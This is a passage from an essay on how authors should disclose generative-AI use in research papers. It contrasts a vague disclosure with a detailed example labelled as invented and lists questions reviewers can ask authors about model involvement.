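In his own AI statement, Mirończuk reports that generative models helped with language, translation and structure, and with finding counterarguments and unstated assumptions. He says that he evaluated everything and takes responsibility. He doesn't name a model or a date, so the statement wouldn't meet JCI's rule or BJPS's. Readers also can't tell which counterarguments came from a model, though by his criterion those might be cases of cognitive delegation. These omissions do little harm to his paper, because it is a philosophical argument and readers can assess the reasons for themselves. In an experimental paper, the same statement would leave readers unsure what had happened to the data.

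Some communities ask authors to take responsibility for text written with a model. In March 2025, LessWrong's moderators told authors that if they use a model, they should vouch for everything in the post and leave out anything they haven't verified or don't understand. Moderators can't tell whether authors have complied, but authors who read the rule at least know what they are promising.

### Two statements for the paper on hedging

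The researcher could write this:

> We used generative AI tools in preparing this manuscript. We reviewed all output and take full responsibility for the content.

The statement is true and includes an acceptance of responsibility, which most authors leave out. But it would be just as true whether the model had fixed two commas or come up with the thesis, so readers can't use it to decide which parts of the paper to check first.

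A more useful statement is longer. (The models and dates are invented.)

> We studied Model A (version 3.2), which answered our 400 questions between 8 and 12 June 2026. In May, before we collected any data, one of us told Model A our thesis and asked for its opinion. It agreed and suggested that competing answers cause hedged wording. We do not count its agreement as evidence, and we do not claim its explanation here because we did not test it. Model B (version 5, from another company) drafted the results and discussion on 2 July 2026 from a prompt that contained our thesis and a list of our claims. We compared each sentence with the list and opened every reference. The draft included advice to users to check hedged answers. That advice led us to count the errors in the other answers, and we found that more than half of all errors were in answers labelled "sure". Model B also wrote the code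 for the table, and we recounted the 400 answers by hand. A person marked the answers without seeing the labels. All prompts and transcripts are in the supplement.

A reader can use most of these details. The version and dates let her repeat the questions while the model is still available. She knows that both prompts contained the thesis, so she won't mistake either model's support for an independent judgement. She also knows that the model under study did not write the discussion, so its descriptions of itself are less likely to have been reported as findings. If she doubts the table, she knows there was a hand count to compare with the code.

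The sentence about marking reports something the models did *not* do. Mohapatra and Pruthi's respondents considered such details the least necessary, but nearly half of ICLR statements included them, often to reassure readers that the ideas were the authors' own. It belongs here because a reader of a paper about models would otherwise wonder whether a model had marked the answers.

The statement is about 190 words, longer than the short paragraph most respondents wanted. The researcher could put two sentences in the paper and the rest in an appendix, as BJPS allows. Writing the statement should take her perhaps half an hour if she kept notes as she worked. If she didn't, she should say which parts she reconstructed from memory.

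The statement is specific enough that a reviewer can test it by choosing one reference and asking her what it found. It still can't prove that she opened every reference.

### Questions a reviewer can ask

A reviewer should put these questions to the authors rather than to a chatbot, since both JCI and BJPS forbid reviewers from giving a manuscript to an AI tool. Reviewers can also ask them about papers with no disclosure, because a good answer requires evidence whether or not a model was involved.

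1. Which claims in the paper began with a model, and what supports each of them now? "We found it convincing" is not support.
2. Where the paper reports a model's judgement, what did the prompt reveal about the authors' own view?
3. Who or what collected, labelled and marked the data, and what did they know about the thesis at the time?
4. How many models, prompts and analyses did the authors try, and how did they choose the ones they report?
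5. If the paper studies a model, did the same model help to write or interpret it?
6. What did a model suggest that the authors rejected, and why? An author who accepted everything may not have been checking.
7. For the paper's central claim, can the authors point to the table, passage or proof step that would have to be wrong for the claim to fail?
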